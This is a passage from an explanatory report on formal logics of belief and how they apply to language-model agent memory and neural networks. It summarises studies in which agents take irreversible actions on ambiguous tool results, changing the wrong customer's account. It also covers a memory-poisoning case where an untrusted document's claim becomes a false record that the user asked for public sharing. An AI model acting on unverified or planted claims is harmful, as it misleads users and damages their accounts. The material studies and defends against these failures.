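Neither robot has stored the sentence "a key is needed", but each can infer it, because the door is locked at every state the robot considers possible and the common ground ensures that a locked door needs a key. At every state robot 1 considers possible, robot 2's base also contains "the door is locked", so robot 1 can infer that robot 2 could draw the same conclusion. Robot 2 has stored nothing about robot 1. It considers it possible that robot 1's base is empty, so it has no belief about what robot 1 believes.

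Robot 1 has stored nothing about its own base either. It therefore considers it possible that its base is empty, so it doesn't even implicitly believe that it believes the door is locked. So the computed relation need not be an equivalence relation, and introspection is not automatic. The model can describe Belardinelli and Zhang's employer, who is wrong about their own beliefs. The employer's base would contain both "one group is better qualified" and "I do not explicitly believe that one group is better qualified".

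Lorini (2019) proves in *Exploiting Belief Bases for Building Rich Epistemic Structures* that implicit belief obeys exactly the laws of standard models with no conditions on the accessibility relation. If the actual state is in the context and every base in the context contains only truths, implicit belief obeys exactly the laws of models where every world is accessible from itself, and we can call it implicit knowledge. In both cases the agent implicitly believes every consequence of its implicit beliefs, so belief bases confine logical omniscience to implicit belief rather than removing it.

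Explicit belief has the opposite defect, because it is not closed under any rule of inference. A robot that has stored only "the door is locked and the porter is there" does not explicitly believe that the door is locked. A real agent draws some conclusions and misses others, so its beliefs lie between the two.

How the sentences are stored also affects what happens when the agent withdraws one. Suppose another robot has stored "the door is locked" and "the porter is there" as separate sentences. Both robots have the same implicit beliefs about the facts. If each deletes every stored sentence that entails "the door is locked", the second robot still believes that the porter is there, but the first loses both beliefs.

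A base that contains both "the door is locked" and "the door is not locked" isn't true at any state, so the agent implicitly believes everything. Lorini avoids this by considering only bases that are consistent with the context. Evidence models instead use maximal consistent families of evidence, and a designer could group stored sentences in the same way.

Bases are also compact. Twenty yes-or-no questions have more than a million possible combinations of answers, while a base might contain three sentences about them. But the agent must then compute what follows from those sentences. Lorini proves that checking a statement against a compact version of the model is PSPACE-hard, which computer scientists believe rules out any fast general method. If the worlds and the accessibility relation are listed in full, the checking time grows only polynomially with the size of the model.

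### Recording what the evidence settles

An agent built on a language model has something like a belief base. Its instructions, messages, tool results and notes are stored as text outside the network's trained weights. Developers have started to give this text the kind of structure found in formal models.

An early example tracked people and used no language-model agent. In *Common Ground Tracking in Multimodal Dialogue*, Khebour, Lai and colleagues (2024) followed ten groups of three people who had to find the weights of five blocks with a balance scale. The system's formal part is a simplified version of van Benthem and Pacuit's evidence model. It sorts propositions into three collections: open questions, propositions for which there is evidence, and facts that everyone accepts. When someone makes a statement, the system adds evidence for it, and the statement becomes a fact once someone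 else accepts it.

For example, if one participant says that the red and blue blocks look "fairly equal" and another replies "yeah, I suppose", the system should record "red equals blue" as a fact. When the first participant adds that both blocks weigh 10 grams, the other says "wait, let's see", so the system should keep this proposition among the evidence.

A small neural network classified each utterance as a statement, an acceptance or a doubt, with an F1 score of 0.61, where 1 is perfect. Khebour and colleagues compared the resulting collections with ones based on human annotations. When the system took the content of each utterance from those annotations, the overlap across the groups ranged from 0.60 to 1.00 for evidence and facts combined, but from 0 to 0.79 for facts alone. The main difficulty was therefore telling whether people had accepted a claim or only stated it.

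The system keeps the distinction between evidence and belief but changes the rule that connects them. In the formal model, belief depends on how all the evidence fits together, whereas in this system a proposition becomes a fact when someone agrees to it. Acceptance also removes the weights inconsistent with the proposition. The system therefore treats agreement as hard evidence, although a group can agree on something false. The system has one record for the whole group and no separate relations for its members.

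Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, use the older model of possible worlds to decide when a language-model agent may do something irreversible. S is the set of possible states of the environment. The agent's evidence σ is the set of states that could have produced what it has observed. A claim φ is also a set of states, and there are three cases:

- The evidence **entails** φ if σ ⊆ φ.
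- The evidence **refutes** φ if σ ∩ φ = ∅.
- Otherwise φ is **open**.

Suppose a user asks an agent to cancel the flight reservation for Sophia Silva. The request presupposes that exactly one reservation matches. If a search returns one reservation and the note "total matches: 2", σ contains only states with two matches, so the evidence refutes the claim. If the search always returns only the first match, σ contains states with one match and states with several, so the claim remains open.

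Under Zhao and colleagues' standard, an agent may act if every claim the request relies on meets one of three requirements: the agent has seen that the claim holds, the user has settled the matter when asked, or the agent tells the user about the doubt while the action can still be undone. They tested 36 earlier models on 16 tasks of this kind, and three newer ones (Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 sol and GPT-6 Astra) on selected conditions. The agents could not undo their actions, so they should not have acted when two records matched. The table gives the share of runs in which they acted. Only one record matches in the first row, so acting is correct there.

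| What the search returns | "Exactly one fits" | Earlier models | Newer models |
|---|---|---|---|
| The only match, from a full list | entailed | 80% | 96–100% |
| The first of two matches, with no warning | open | 79% | 93–100% |
| The first of two matches, with a note that others may exist | open | 79% | 3–14% |
| The first of two matches, and a count of two | refuted | 54% | 0% |
| Both matches | refuted | 20% | 0% |

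More reasoning can't help with an unmarked first match. If everything an agent can look up is the same in a world with one reservation and a world with two, the agent is equally likely in both to act before asking its first question, because its behaviour can depend only on what it has received. Zhao and colleagues extend the result to nearly indistinguishable worlds, where the difference in behaviour can be no larger than the difference between the agent's possible observations.

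The same problem occurs in a widely used test of customer-service agents, whose lookup tool returns the first customer with a given name and postcode. When Zhao and colleagues added a second customer with the same details and placed that customer first, 13 earlier models changed the wrong account in about a quarter of conversations, and two newer models did so in about a fifth. They then changed the tool to request the user's street and return an account only if the street matched. With a truthful user who knew the street, the agents could not change the wrong account, and they completed 66.5% of tasks, compared with 66.0% when only one customer had the given name and postcode.

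This model uses only hard evidence, with no ranking or weights, so the agent must look or ask even when a second match is very unlikely. It also assumes that whoever computes σ knows how the tool works. The tool that silently returned only the first match had the same description as the one that returned every match. An agent that trusted the description would conclude that only one reservation existed and rule out the actual state.

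### Recording sources and hypotheses

An agent that keeps notes between conversations also needs to know where its notes came from. *Stored Is Not Supported* (He and Yu, 2026) describes an agent that reads in an untrusted document that the user prefers to share information publicly. When the agent summarises its notes, the claim ends up in the user's profile. In a later conversation, the agent tells the user, "You asked me to share this information publicly."

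He and Yu's design stores each claim with its type, the period when it is valid, the people who may see it and links to the entries it depends on. The types include observed events, reports from an identified source, conclusions drawn from other entries, unverified retrievals and the model's own prior assumptions. Nothing that depends on an unverified entry can become an observation or a report, however often the agent summarises it. The document's claim therefore can't become a record of something the user said.

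The links also help with two problems from earlier models: how to avoid counting repeated messages as independent reports, and how to withdraw one message without losing other evidence for the same claim. In He and Yu's design, two claims are independent only if each traces back to at least one recognised source and they share none, so four couriers who repeat one message count once. If the agent withdraws an entry, a claim keeps its support as long as at least one complete set of entries supporting it remains valid.

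If two well-supported claims conflict, the system marks the answer as both supported and conflicted. This resembles having evidence for φ and for its negation in an evidence model, except that the system has no rule for deriving a belief. It also has no worlds, ranking or probabilities, and it keeps support separate from truth, so whether a claim is supported does not determine whether it is true.

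Before the agent makes a statement about itself or its user, a final check compares the statement with the stored claims. He and Yu tested their rules on 24 cases they had written themselves. The rules allowed all five supported statements and blocked or qualified all 19 unsafe ones. A simpler rule that checked only source labels let through 18 of the 19. The test shows that the program follows its rules on structured inputs. It used no language model, and the program can't yet extract claims from ordinary text, which it would need to do in practice.

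Scientific research requires the agent to keep track of competing explanations as well as sources. Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration*, present EpiCompass, a system that maintains a record with four parts:

- D, the experiments so far and their outcomes;
- H, the hypotheses the agent has proposed and kept;
- b, a degree of belief in each hypothesis in H, with a total of 1;
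- U, directions that the agent has noticed but not yet explored.

In one test environment, the agent has to discover an altered law of gravity. It chooses the masses of two bodies and the distance between them, and observes the force. After each experiment, EpiCompass labels every outcome as supporting, conflicting with or neutral towards each hypothesis. The language model then reads the labels and assigns the degrees of belief. When it needs a new hypothesis, it generates four candidates and selects one, taking into account the evidence and the novelty of the direction.

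D, H and b correspond to the evidence, hypothesis space and posterior of a weighted model. But the language model chooses the values in b by judgement, so they may not follow from a prior and likelihoods. They also add up to 1 even if every hypothesis in H is wrong. U is more unusual, because the formal models of learning can't represent a possibility until the modeller supplies it. U describes in words where new hypotheses might lie, without assigning them any belief. Because D keeps every outcome, EpiCompass can test a new hypothesis against all the old evidence, as a robot must do if it only thinks that a door might be jammed after pushing it.

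EpiCompass found the correct form of more hidden physical laws than the best competing method, by 5 to 9 percentage points across three language models. With the smallest Gemini model tested, it found 60.9%, compared with 53.7% for the best competitor. When Yu and colleagues removed the belief updates, this fell to 57.7%, although accuracy on the simplest group of tasks rose from 78.4% to 82.4%. On a chemistry benchmark, removing the updates reduced accuracy from 79.0% to 67.9%. On the physical laws, also removing the final check against the record reduced accuracy to 54.6%, and then removing the selection among several candidates reduced it to 47.8%. This last drop was the largest, so recording beliefs accounts for only part of the improvement.

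### What the agent was given and what it used

A written record shows what information an agent was given, which may differ from what it used. Zhao and colleagues' results show this difference. A count of two reservations refutes the same claim as a list of both, so under their definition the agent is not permitted to act in either case. But the earlier models acted far more often with the count than with the list. Most of them could report the count correctly when asked separately, and most of those still acted in at least a quarter of runs. Many mentioned the count in their reasoning before acting.

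Whether an agent had opened the second reservation record better predicted what it would do. Agents that opened it rarely went on to act, while those that didn't acted in about three quarters of runs. When Zhao and colleagues raised the reasoning effort of one model, gpt-oss-120b, the share of runs in which it opened the second record rose from under 10% to over 90%. At the higher effort, it acted in under 5% of runs with two records. The information available from the first search was the same throughout.

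EpiCompass, which lays out the evidence and hypotheses for the agent, reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Yu and colleagues examined 243 runs with and without the system. With it, the share of runs in which the agent made claims its own data did not support fell from 25.1% to 19.8%, and the share in which the agent recognised conflicting evidence but failed to revise its belief fell from 15.7% to 9.5%.

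Some researchers try to check each step of an agent's reasoning against its evidence. For *Do LLM Agents Know How to Ground, Recover, and Assess?*, Shao, Lin and colleagues (2025) had experts label 190 records of agents searching for answers, with more than 1,800 steps. The experts marked whether the evidence the agent had retrieved supported the factual content of a reasoning step. They also rated whether the evidence was clear and whether it was sufficient, which helps show if the agent answered too early. Shao and colleagues applied the method to 28,493 records, using language models as judges, and found that agents trained by reinforcement learning were good at gathering evidence but weaker at reasoning from it.

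Such labels can show that a step has no support in the evidence, but not that a supported step depended on that evidence, because the model may have learned the same fact in training and would have written the same sentence without searching. Liu, Padmanabhan and Viswanathan (2026) argue in *Before Agents Decide* that a list of tool calls is not enough to audit a decision. They want the record to include the pending decision, the evidence before and after each step, and what the agent expected the step to change. This would make the agent's stated reasons easier to inspect, but those reasons could still differ from what determined the action.

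Lorini's work contains a formal version of the same difficulty. In a belief-base model, an agent considers possible exactly those states in the context that make everything in its base true. He also defines looser models, in which the agent may rule out further states for no recorded reason. He proves that any statement about explicit and implicit belief that is true in some looser model is also true in some strict model, so no single such statement can show that an agent's beliefs go beyond its record. In a language-model agent, the unrecorded reasons would include whatever the network learned in training.

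Experiments can provide better evidence by changing one entry in the record and leaving everything else the same. Because Zhao and colleagues chose what each search returned, they can attribute the difference between the count and the list to the way the tool presented the second reservation. Such experiments show how an entry affects behaviour on average over many runs, but not what produced a particular decision. To find that out, researchers would have to look inside the network, for instance by trying to read its beliefs from its activations.

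## Neural networks interpreted as plausibility models

One way to read beliefs from a neural network's activations is to treat the network as a model for a logic of belief. In 1991, Christian Balkenius and Peter Gärdenfors noticed that activation spreading through a network behaves like reasoning about what is typical. Hannes Leitgeb proved this in 2001 for inhibition nets, whose connections excite or inhibit but have no weights, and extended the result to other architectures in 2003. Schultz Kisby (2024) recounts this history in *Logical Dynamics of Neural Network Learning*. Leitgeb also showed that inhibition nets and simple weighted networks spread activation in the same ways, so we can use weighted networks here.

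### Activation as conditional belief

In these networks each neuron is either active or inactive. A neuron fires if the weights of its connections from active neurons add up to at least some threshold. The connections form no loops, so activation passes through the network once and settles. If we switch on a set S of neurons and keep them on, Prop(S) is the set of all neurons that are active at the end. The conditional "φ's are typically ψ" then has a simple truth clause:

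φ ⇒ ψ is true if and only if every neuron in [ψ] is in Prop([φ]).

Here [φ] is the set of neurons that the modeller chooses to stand for φ. Each neuron detects a feature, so a larger set gives a more specific description. The set for "bird and black-and-white" is therefore the union of the sets for "bird" and "black-and-white", whereas in the earlier models a conjunction was the intersection of two sets of worlds.

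Leitgeb proved that the valid laws for ⇒ are exactly those of a system called loop-cumulative logic. In terms of Prop, its main principles are:

- **Inclusion:** S ⊆ Prop(S).
- **Idempotence:** Prop(Prop(S)) = Prop(S).
- **Cumulativity:** if S ⊆ S′ ⊆ Prop(S), then Prop(S′) = Prop(S). Adding something the network already concludes changes nothing.
- **Loop:** if S₀ leads to S₁, S₁ to S₂ and so on back to S₀, then all of them lead to the same conclusions.

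The network is not monotonic because some of its weights are negative, so a larger input can switch off a neuron that a smaller one switches on. Similarly, an agent can believe that an animal flies given that it is a bird, but not given that it is a penguin.

### One Hebbian update by hand

The psychologist Donald Hebb proposed in 1949 that the connection between two neurons grows stronger when they are active together. Kisby, Blanco and Moss (2022), in *The Logic of Hebbian Learning*, turn this rule into a logical operator. To learn from an input S, we first let its activation spread and then strengthen the connections between active neurons:

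W′(m, n) = W(m, n) + η if m and n are both in Prop(S), and W′(m, n) = W(m, n) otherwise.

W(m, n) is the weight of the connection from m to n, and η is the learning rate. The formula [φ⁺]ψ means that ψ holds after one such update on φ.

Their example is an eight-neuron network that learns about penguins. Five of the neurons are enough to show how it works. Three are inputs: b (bird), w (black-and-white) and q (four-legged). The other two are g (stays on the ground) and f (flies). The threshold and the learning rate are both 1. The connections q→g and b→f have weight 1, g→f has weight −1, and the other connections from inputs to g and f have weight 0.

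A penguin switches on b and w. The sum at g is 0, so g stays off. The sum at f is 1, so the network wrongly classifies penguins as flying. We then show it a zebra, {w, q}. The sum at g is 1, so g fires, and the sum at f is −1, so f stays off. The active neurons are w, q and g, so the update raises w→g from 0 to 1 and q→g from 1 to 2.

| Input | Active neurons before the zebra | Active neurons after it |
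|---|---|---|
| Bird, {b} | b, f | b, f |
| Penguin, {b, w} | b, w, f | b, w, g |
| Zebra, {w, q} | w, q, g | w, q, g |

After the update, a penguin switches on g, which cancels the signal from b to f. "Birds typically fly" is still true, and "penguins typically fly" is now false. Kisby and colleagues say their network learns that penguins do not fly, which is slightly too strong. The update only removes the conclusion that penguins fly. Their definitions represent "does not fly" by all the neurons outside [flies], and a penguin doesn't switch on all of those.

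The example also refutes No Surprises, an axiom in the 2022 paper that requires every conclusion the network draws from an input before an update to survive the update. But f was in Prop({b, w}) before the zebra and is not in it afterwards, and the paper's own penguin example also violates the axiom. The argument for the axiom was that stronger connections can only extend activation, but strengthening a connection to an inhibiting neuron can reduce it. A second axiom, Typicality Preservation, implies that after learning φ, an input ψ can activate only neurons that φ or ψ activated before. This fails for a neuron that needs two signals, one that only φ provided before the update and one that only ψ provided. If ψ shares a neuron with φ, the update can let ψ provide both signals and so activate the neuron.

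The 2022 paper formally requires each neuron's output to increase strictly with its inputs, which is impossible for an output that can only be 0 or 1. If we relax this to "never decreases", as the later work does, the two axioms fail as described.

### Learning until nothing changes

Schultz Kisby, Blanco and Moss (2024), in *What Do Hebbian Learners Learn?*, repeat the update on the same input until further repetition makes no difference to how activation spreads. At that point the strengthened weights outweigh any inhibition, so when one neuron in Prop(A) is active, it switches on every later neuron in Prop(A). Their main theorem describes the result using only the original network. Write Prop* for the spread of activation after the network has learned A in this way, and Reach(S) for S together with all neurons that some path of connections leads to from S. Then, for any input B,

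Prop*(B) = Prop(B ∪ (Prop(A) ∩ Reach(Prop(A) ∩ Prop(B)))).

To check this on the penguin, let A be the zebra and B the penguin, so that Prop(A) = {w, q, g} and Prop(B) = {b, w, f}. The two sets share only w, from which we can reach w, g and f. Of these, w and g are in Prop(A), and adding them to the input gives {b, w, g}, which activates nothing further in the original network. A single update already reaches the fixed point in this network, so it gave the same result. Birds still fly because learning A has no effect on B when Prop(A) and Prop(B) have no neuron in common.

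Written as a formula, the theorem becomes a reduction axiom:

[φ]⟨T⟩ψ ↔ ⟨T⟩([φ]ψ ∨ (⟨T⟩φ ∧ ⟨K⟩(⟨T⟩φ ∧ ⟨T⟩[φ]ψ))).

Here [φ] means "after learning φ", ⟨T⟩ stands for Prop and ⟨K⟩ stands for Reach. This later logic treats sets of neurons like sets of worlds, so "and" is intersection and "or" is union. Simpler axioms move [φ] past "not", "and" and ⟨K⟩, and remove it from in front of basic statements. Together they let us rewrite any statement about the network after learning as a statement about the network before learning. Van Benthem's law for hard evidence does the same for plausibility models.

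The formula above follows from the theorem. The paper states the law for the dual operator T, defined as ¬⟨T⟩¬, but prints Tφ where the derivation gives T¬φ. The printed version fails in the five-neuron network. This error does not affect the theorem about Prop*, which Schultz Kisby and colleagues also verified with the proof assistant Lean.

They describe their result as the first completeness theorem for any learning rule on neural networks. If we have complete axioms for ⟨T⟩ and ⟨K⟩, adding the reduction axioms gives complete axioms for learning. They list candidate axioms for ⟨T⟩ and ⟨K⟩ that appear sound, but leave open whether these are complete. With complete axioms for both, we could write down a requirement such as "the network classifies ψ as ρ both before and after learning φ" and construct a network that meets it.

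### Connections as weighted defaults

Real networks usually have graded activations. In *Weighted defeasible knowledge bases and a multipreference semantics*, Giordano and Theseider Dupré (2020) interpret such networks as collections of defaults, or rules that allow exceptions. Each neuron is a concept, each input is an individual, and the neuron's activation is the degree to which the individual falls under the concept. Each connection becomes a weighted default. In our example, the neuron f gives the defaults "typical flying things are birds", with weight 1, and "typical flying things stay on the ground", with weight −1. In *Weighted Conditional EL^⊥ Knowledge Bases with Integer Weights*, Giordano and Theseider Dupré (2021) interpret such weights as the plausibility or implausibility of the defaults.

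Each concept then has its own ordering of the individuals. After the zebra update, the bird ranks highest as a flying thing, followed by the penguin and the zebra, because their weighted sums at f are 1, 0 and −1. *From Common Sense Reasoning to Neural Network Models through Multiple Preferences* (2021), by Giordano, Gliozzi and Theseider Dupré, calls a model coherent if ranking individuals by how much they fall under each concept gives the same order, ties included, as ranking them by weighted sum. This condition suits neurons whose output always rises with the sum. Our step neurons violate it, because f outputs 0 for both the penguin and the zebra even though their sums differ.

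This approach is closer to the networks used in practice, and it provides an explicit ordering. But it orders individuals by how typical they are, rather than ordering possible worlds, and it describes a network whose weights are already fixed.

### Extensions to gradient descent

Most networks learn by gradient descent, which changes each weight in the direction that reduces the error on labelled examples. Backpropagation calculates those changes. Schultz Kisby and colleagues left open whether their analysis could extend to backpropagation. Two papers from 2025 address this question in different ways.

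Aravanis (2025), in *Machine Learning as Iterated Belief Change à la Darwiche and Pearl*, considers networks with yes-or-no inputs and a yes-or-no output. Each combination of inputs is a world, and the network's belief is the set of worlds for which it outputs yes. In one experiment, a network with three inputs learned to output yes when at least two inputs were yes. Its belief at first contained all eight worlds, then lost the world where every input was no, and after two more changes contained exactly the four correct worlds.

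Aravanis proves that if training meets a certain condition, we can describe every step as a lexicographic revision followed by a contraction, an operation that gives up a belief. In effect, the condition is that the network changes its answer to each input at most once during training. Aravanis observed this in two small experiments, the second with 30 images of handwritten digits, but notes that nothing guarantees it. A network that gets an example right, then wrong, then right again violates the condition.

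The theorem shows less about learning than it may seem to. The proof constructs the sentence for each revision by comparing the network's answers before and after the step. It uses no training examples and no facts about the network other than its sequence of answers. The same description would therefore fit a hand-edited lookup table, as long as no entry changed twice. The proof also supplies the plausibility ordering of the worlds rather than deriving it from the weights.

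*Łukasiewicz Logic with Actions for Neural Networks training* (Leuştean and Macovei, 2025) represents a neural network as a formula and each training step as a deduction, using a logic whose truth values are numbers between 0 and 1. In the paper's example, the target output is 0.8 and the network's output is 0.626. The error exceeds the allowed 0.1, so a state with updated weights can be deduced from an axiom. The logic can also be used to prove facts about the training procedure, such as that it stops after a set number of rounds. The paper doesn't interpret the network as having beliefs or a plausibility ordering.

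| Work | Networks covered | Learning rule | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leitgeb (2001) | inhibition nets, equivalent to binary feed-forward networks | none | complete laws for ⇒ |
| Kisby and colleagues | binary feed-forward networks | one Hebbian update | claimed soundness, but two axioms fail |
| Schultz Kisby and colleagues | the same, with step activation and direct connections from each layer to every later one | Hebbian updates to a fixed point | complete if the base logic is |
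| Giordano and Theseider Dupré | multilayer perceptrons with graded activation | none | an interpretation as weighted defaults |
| Aravanis | feed-forward networks with binary inputs and one binary output | backpropagation | revision plus contraction, if each answer changes at most once |
| Leuştean and Macovei | multilayer perceptrons with activation clipped to between 0 and 1 | backpropagation | training steps as deductions |

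The direct connections in the third row matter for the proof, and ordinary layered networks lack them. In *Neurosymbolic Deep Learning Semantics*, d'Avila Garcez and Odense (2025) still describe AI as a new language of science without a semantics, and argue that logic can provide one.

### Does the ordering record evidence?

It is not obvious that these networks are plausibility models. Sarit Kraus, Daniel Lehmann and Menachem Magidor showed in 1990 that any set of conditionals obeying the loop-cumulative laws comes from some ordering, but this ordering is on sets of worlds, not single worlds. In a plausibility model, whatever the agent believes conditional on each of φ and ψ, it also believes conditional on "φ or ψ". The network breaks this rule. After the zebra example, w alone activates g, and so does q alone. But "black-and-white or four-legged" corresponds to the neurons that w and q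 have in common, and since there are none, it activates nothing.

Schultz Kisby and colleagues call iterated Hebbian learning a kind of plausibility upgrade because it changes what is typical without changing reachability. They leave open exactly how it relates to the standard upgrades. One difference is that a robot believes that the door is locked after a radical upgrade with "the door is locked", but our network doesn't conclude that there is a zebra after learning from one. With no input, the network still activates nothing, and learning changes only what it concludes when it is given an input.

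The best argument that these networks contain evidence relies on the weights, not the ordering. The weight of w→g is 1 after one zebra and 100 after a hundred. The two networks draw the same conclusions from every input, so any ordering we derive from those conclusions is the same. A plausibility ranking therefore could not represent this kind of difference between the robot with a single report and the one with a hundred mornings of experience. Perhaps the weights are the evidence, and activation computes the beliefs that follow from it.

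The weights don't record each piece of evidence separately, though. A programmer who set w→g to 1 and q→g to 2 by hand would produce the same network as observing one zebra would. *Reduction Axioms for Iterated Hebbian Learning* (Schultz Kisby, Blanco and Moss, 2024) reports Leitgeb's 2018 result that we can build a network to satisfy a given set of conditionals, so a network can have all the right conditional beliefs without having observed anything.

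Even when every change does come from an observation, the result depends on the order. Suppose we show the original network one zebra and one penguin:

| Order | Birds typically fly | Penguins typically fly |
|---|---|---|
| Zebra, then penguin | no | no |
| Penguin, then zebra | yes | yes |

If the zebra comes first, the penguin activates g, and the update strengthens the connection from "bird" to "stays on the ground". If the penguin comes first, it activates f, and the update strengthens the connection from "bird" to "flies". The network received no input about whether the penguin flew in either case. Hebb's rule strengthens connections between all active neurons, so it treats the network's own conclusions the same way as its input. He and Yu's design for agent memory labels an agent's conclusions to prevent this confusion.

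We also cannot withdraw an observation by reversing its changes. Suppose we train the network on the zebra and then the penguin, and then subtract what the zebra added to w→g and q→g. The connection from b to g still has weight 1, so the network still classifies birds as not flying. A network trained only on the penguin would classify them as flying. The subtraction doesn't undo the zebra's effect on how the network learned from the penguin.

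To show that a network contains evidence in the sense of van Benthem and Pacuit, we would need a rule that extracts a collection of evidence from its weights and meets three conditions:

1. The conditional beliefs that follow from the collection match how activation spreads.
2. Learning from an observation adds a corresponding piece of evidence to the collection.
3. Removing that piece, by a suitable change to the weights, leaves the network as if the observation had never happened.

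For one-step Hebbian learning, no rule can meet the first two conditions if the piece of evidence that an observation adds depends only on that observation. The zebra and the penguin would then add the same two pieces in either order and lead to the same beliefs, but the network's beliefs depend on the order. This argument doesn't apply to a model that also ranks evidence by when it arrived, but that ranking would have to be recoverable from the weights too. Aravanis's theorem doesn't supply such a rule for gradient descent, because the revisions in the theorem don't correspond to training examples.

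Any such rule would also depend on knowing which neurons stand for which propositions. In the five-neuron network, we decided that b means "bird". Kisby and colleagues also assume that the set of neurons for each proposition is known in advance, and call this a major unresolved empirical issue. In a large trained network, researchers have to identify these sets by experiment.

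## World-models inside trained systems: tests of whether the formal models apply

Researchers who study what a large network's activations represent often say they are looking for a world-model, a structure inside the trained system that tracks the states of its environment and how they change. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that researchers also use the term for learned simulators, video generators and models that predict observations and actions together. The formal models of belief need a more specific structure. A video generator, for example, might produce convincing footage of a door opening without containing anything that corresponds to uncertainty about whether the door is locked.

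### What a trained system would have to contain

Suppose a neural network controls the delivery robot. A model with worlds, an accessibility relation ∼ and an ordering ≤ describes this network only if it meets five requirements.

| Requirement | What we should find in the robot | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| A set of states | It treats two routes to the same place alike, and a locked door differently from an unlocked one | Its later behaviour depends on how it reached a state, or ignores which state it is in |
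| A fixed meaning for propositions | The same internal structure stands for "locked" at every door and in every wording | The structure stands for "locked" in one question and for something else in another |
| A boundary between excluded and open states | Once it has checked the lock, it stops allowing for the other possibility | It treats impossible states and very unlikely ones the same way |
| A stable ranking | It favours "unlocked" whether we ask it or watch where it goes | The order reverses from one task to another |
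| An update rule | Its evidence, its ranking and a new message together determine its next ranking | The same starting point and message lead to different rankings |

Any possible-worlds model needs the first two. The third gives ∼, the fourth gives ≤, and the fifth covers learning. In a weighted model, probabilities replace the ranking.

In many experiments, researchers look for these structures with a probe, a small separate program they train to read some property from a network's activations. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but the network may not use it. Similarly, a program can extract from a camera image the information that a door is open, but the camera has no beliefs about the door.

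### Hidden states in a small transformer

The clearest positive result comes from small networks trained on data from sources the researchers built. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on symbols generated by hidden Markov models. A hidden Markov model is always in one of several hidden states. At each step it emits a symbol and moves to a new state, with fixed probabilities. The network receives only the symbols.

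In the introductory example, the source prints 0, then 1, then a random bit, and repeats this forever. We can name its three states "zero", "one" and "random", after what it prints next. An ideal observer knows how the source works but not where in the cycle it starts.

| Symbols seen | Probability of "zero" | Probability of "one" | Probability of "random" | Chance that the next symbol is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
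| none | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 1, 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |

If b(s) is the observer's probability for state s, its probability for state s′ after it sees symbol x is

b′(s′) = Σ b(s) Pr(x, s′ | s) / Pr(x),

where the sum runs over all states s, and Pr(x, s′ | s) is the probability that the source prints x and moves to s′ when it is in s. This is Bayes' rule for a world that changes between observations. The learning models earlier in the report kept the actual world fixed.

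The last two rows of the table give the same prediction for the next symbol but not for the one after it. The symbol after next is certain to be 0 after the sequence 0, 1, but is 0 only a quarter of the time after 1, 0. So a network that had to predict only one symbol at a time would still do better in the long run if it distinguished the two cases.

Shai and colleagues trained networks on two harder sources, with three and five hidden states. For the first, the ideal observer's possible distributions over the three states form a fractal when plotted in a triangle. The researchers fitted a single linear map from the network's 64 activation values to the three probabilities, and its output reproduced the fractal, even when they fitted the map on 20% of the data and tested it on the rest. The pattern collapsed when they shuffled which distribution belonged to which input, so the fitting alone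 had not produced it.

The second source can be used to test whether the network stores more than its next prediction, because many of the source's 36 distinct distributions predict the same next symbol. Distances between the network's representations closely matched distances between the ideal distributions (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match), but matched distances between next-symbol predictions much less well (R² = 0.31). The researchers had to combine activations from all the layers to find this pattern.

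For these sources, the network meets the first two requirements fairly well, because one fixed map gives the probability of each state for every input. These probabilities also rank the states. The boundary between excluded and open states is less certain, because an approximate map can't distinguish a probability of zero from a very small one. We also don't know the network's update rule. Its distributions change as Bayes' rule requires, but Shai and colleagues did not test whether it calculates each one from the previous one. A transformer can use the whole sequence, so it could instead calculate each distribution from scratch.

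The sources produced only two or three symbols, whereas a language model has a vocabulary of more than 50,000. For natural language or a board game, the full distribution would need more dimensions than the network has. A larger network could therefore store only a compressed version. Shai and colleagues leave open which information it would keep.

### Merging and separating states

We can also test for states without looking inside the network. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, use the Myhill–Nerode theorem, which applies to systems with finitely many states. It says that two states are different exactly when some sequence of further steps is possible from one but not from the other. A network that tracks the states should therefore allow the same continuations after any two histories that lead to the same state, and different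 continuations after histories that lead to different states.

Checking only whether the next step is legal is a much weaker test. In one of their examples, players drop disks into a grid with seven columns and 1,000 rows until it is full. A program that picks a column at random contains no information about the board, but its move is legal in more than 99% of states, because few states have a full column.

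The transformers in the main experiment were trained on directions for taxi journeys in Manhattan, using a map with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each sequence gave the start, the destination and the turns. One network learned from shortest routes, one from shortest routes with noise added to imitate traffic, and one from random routes. A state is the current intersection together with the destination.

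| Training routes | Next turn is legal | A probe finds the intersection | Pairs of routes to the same state treated alike | Differences between states that the network detects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | about 100% | 91% | 10% | 20% |
| Shortest, with noise | about 100% | 92% | 5% | 24% |
| Random | about 100% | 99% | 50% | 100% |

The first network does very well on the usual tests, and 97% of the routes it generated were the shortest possible. A probe could nearly always read the current intersection from its activations. But when two routes led to the same state, the network allowed the same continuations after both in only a tenth of cases. This suggests that the network's activations encoded the intersection, but the network did not consistently use it as its state.

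The merging test is strict because a single continuation that the network allows after one route but not the other counts as a failure. A score of 10% therefore doesn't mean that 90% of the network's map is wrong. Detours are a more practical measure. When the researchers replaced 1% of the first network's turns with random legal ones, the share of valid journeys fell from 99% to 69%. When they replaced half the turns of the network trained on random routes, 97% of its journeys were still valid. Transformers can therefore learn much of this structure if their training data is varied enough. Vafa and colleagues found the same pattern in the board game Othello, where a network trained on synthetic games passed both tests and one trained on championship games did poorly.

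They also tested eight language models on a puzzle with an explicit hypothesis space. Three people sit in three seats, and a state is the set of seating arrangements that the statements so far allow. "A is in seat 1 and B is in seat 2" and "B is in seat 2 and C is in seat 3" both leave only the arrangement A, B, C, so a model should accept the same further statements after each. GPT-4 solved every puzzle in which the statements fixed the whole arrangement. But when two sets of statements left the same arrangements open, it accepted the same further statements after both in only 21% of cases. The best score on this consistency test was 53%, for Qwen 1.5 (110B). These models date from 2024 or earlier, so their scores don't indicate how current systems would perform. The results do show that a system can answer correctly when only one world remains possible, yet fail to handle sets of open worlds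 consistently.

### Putting the states to new uses

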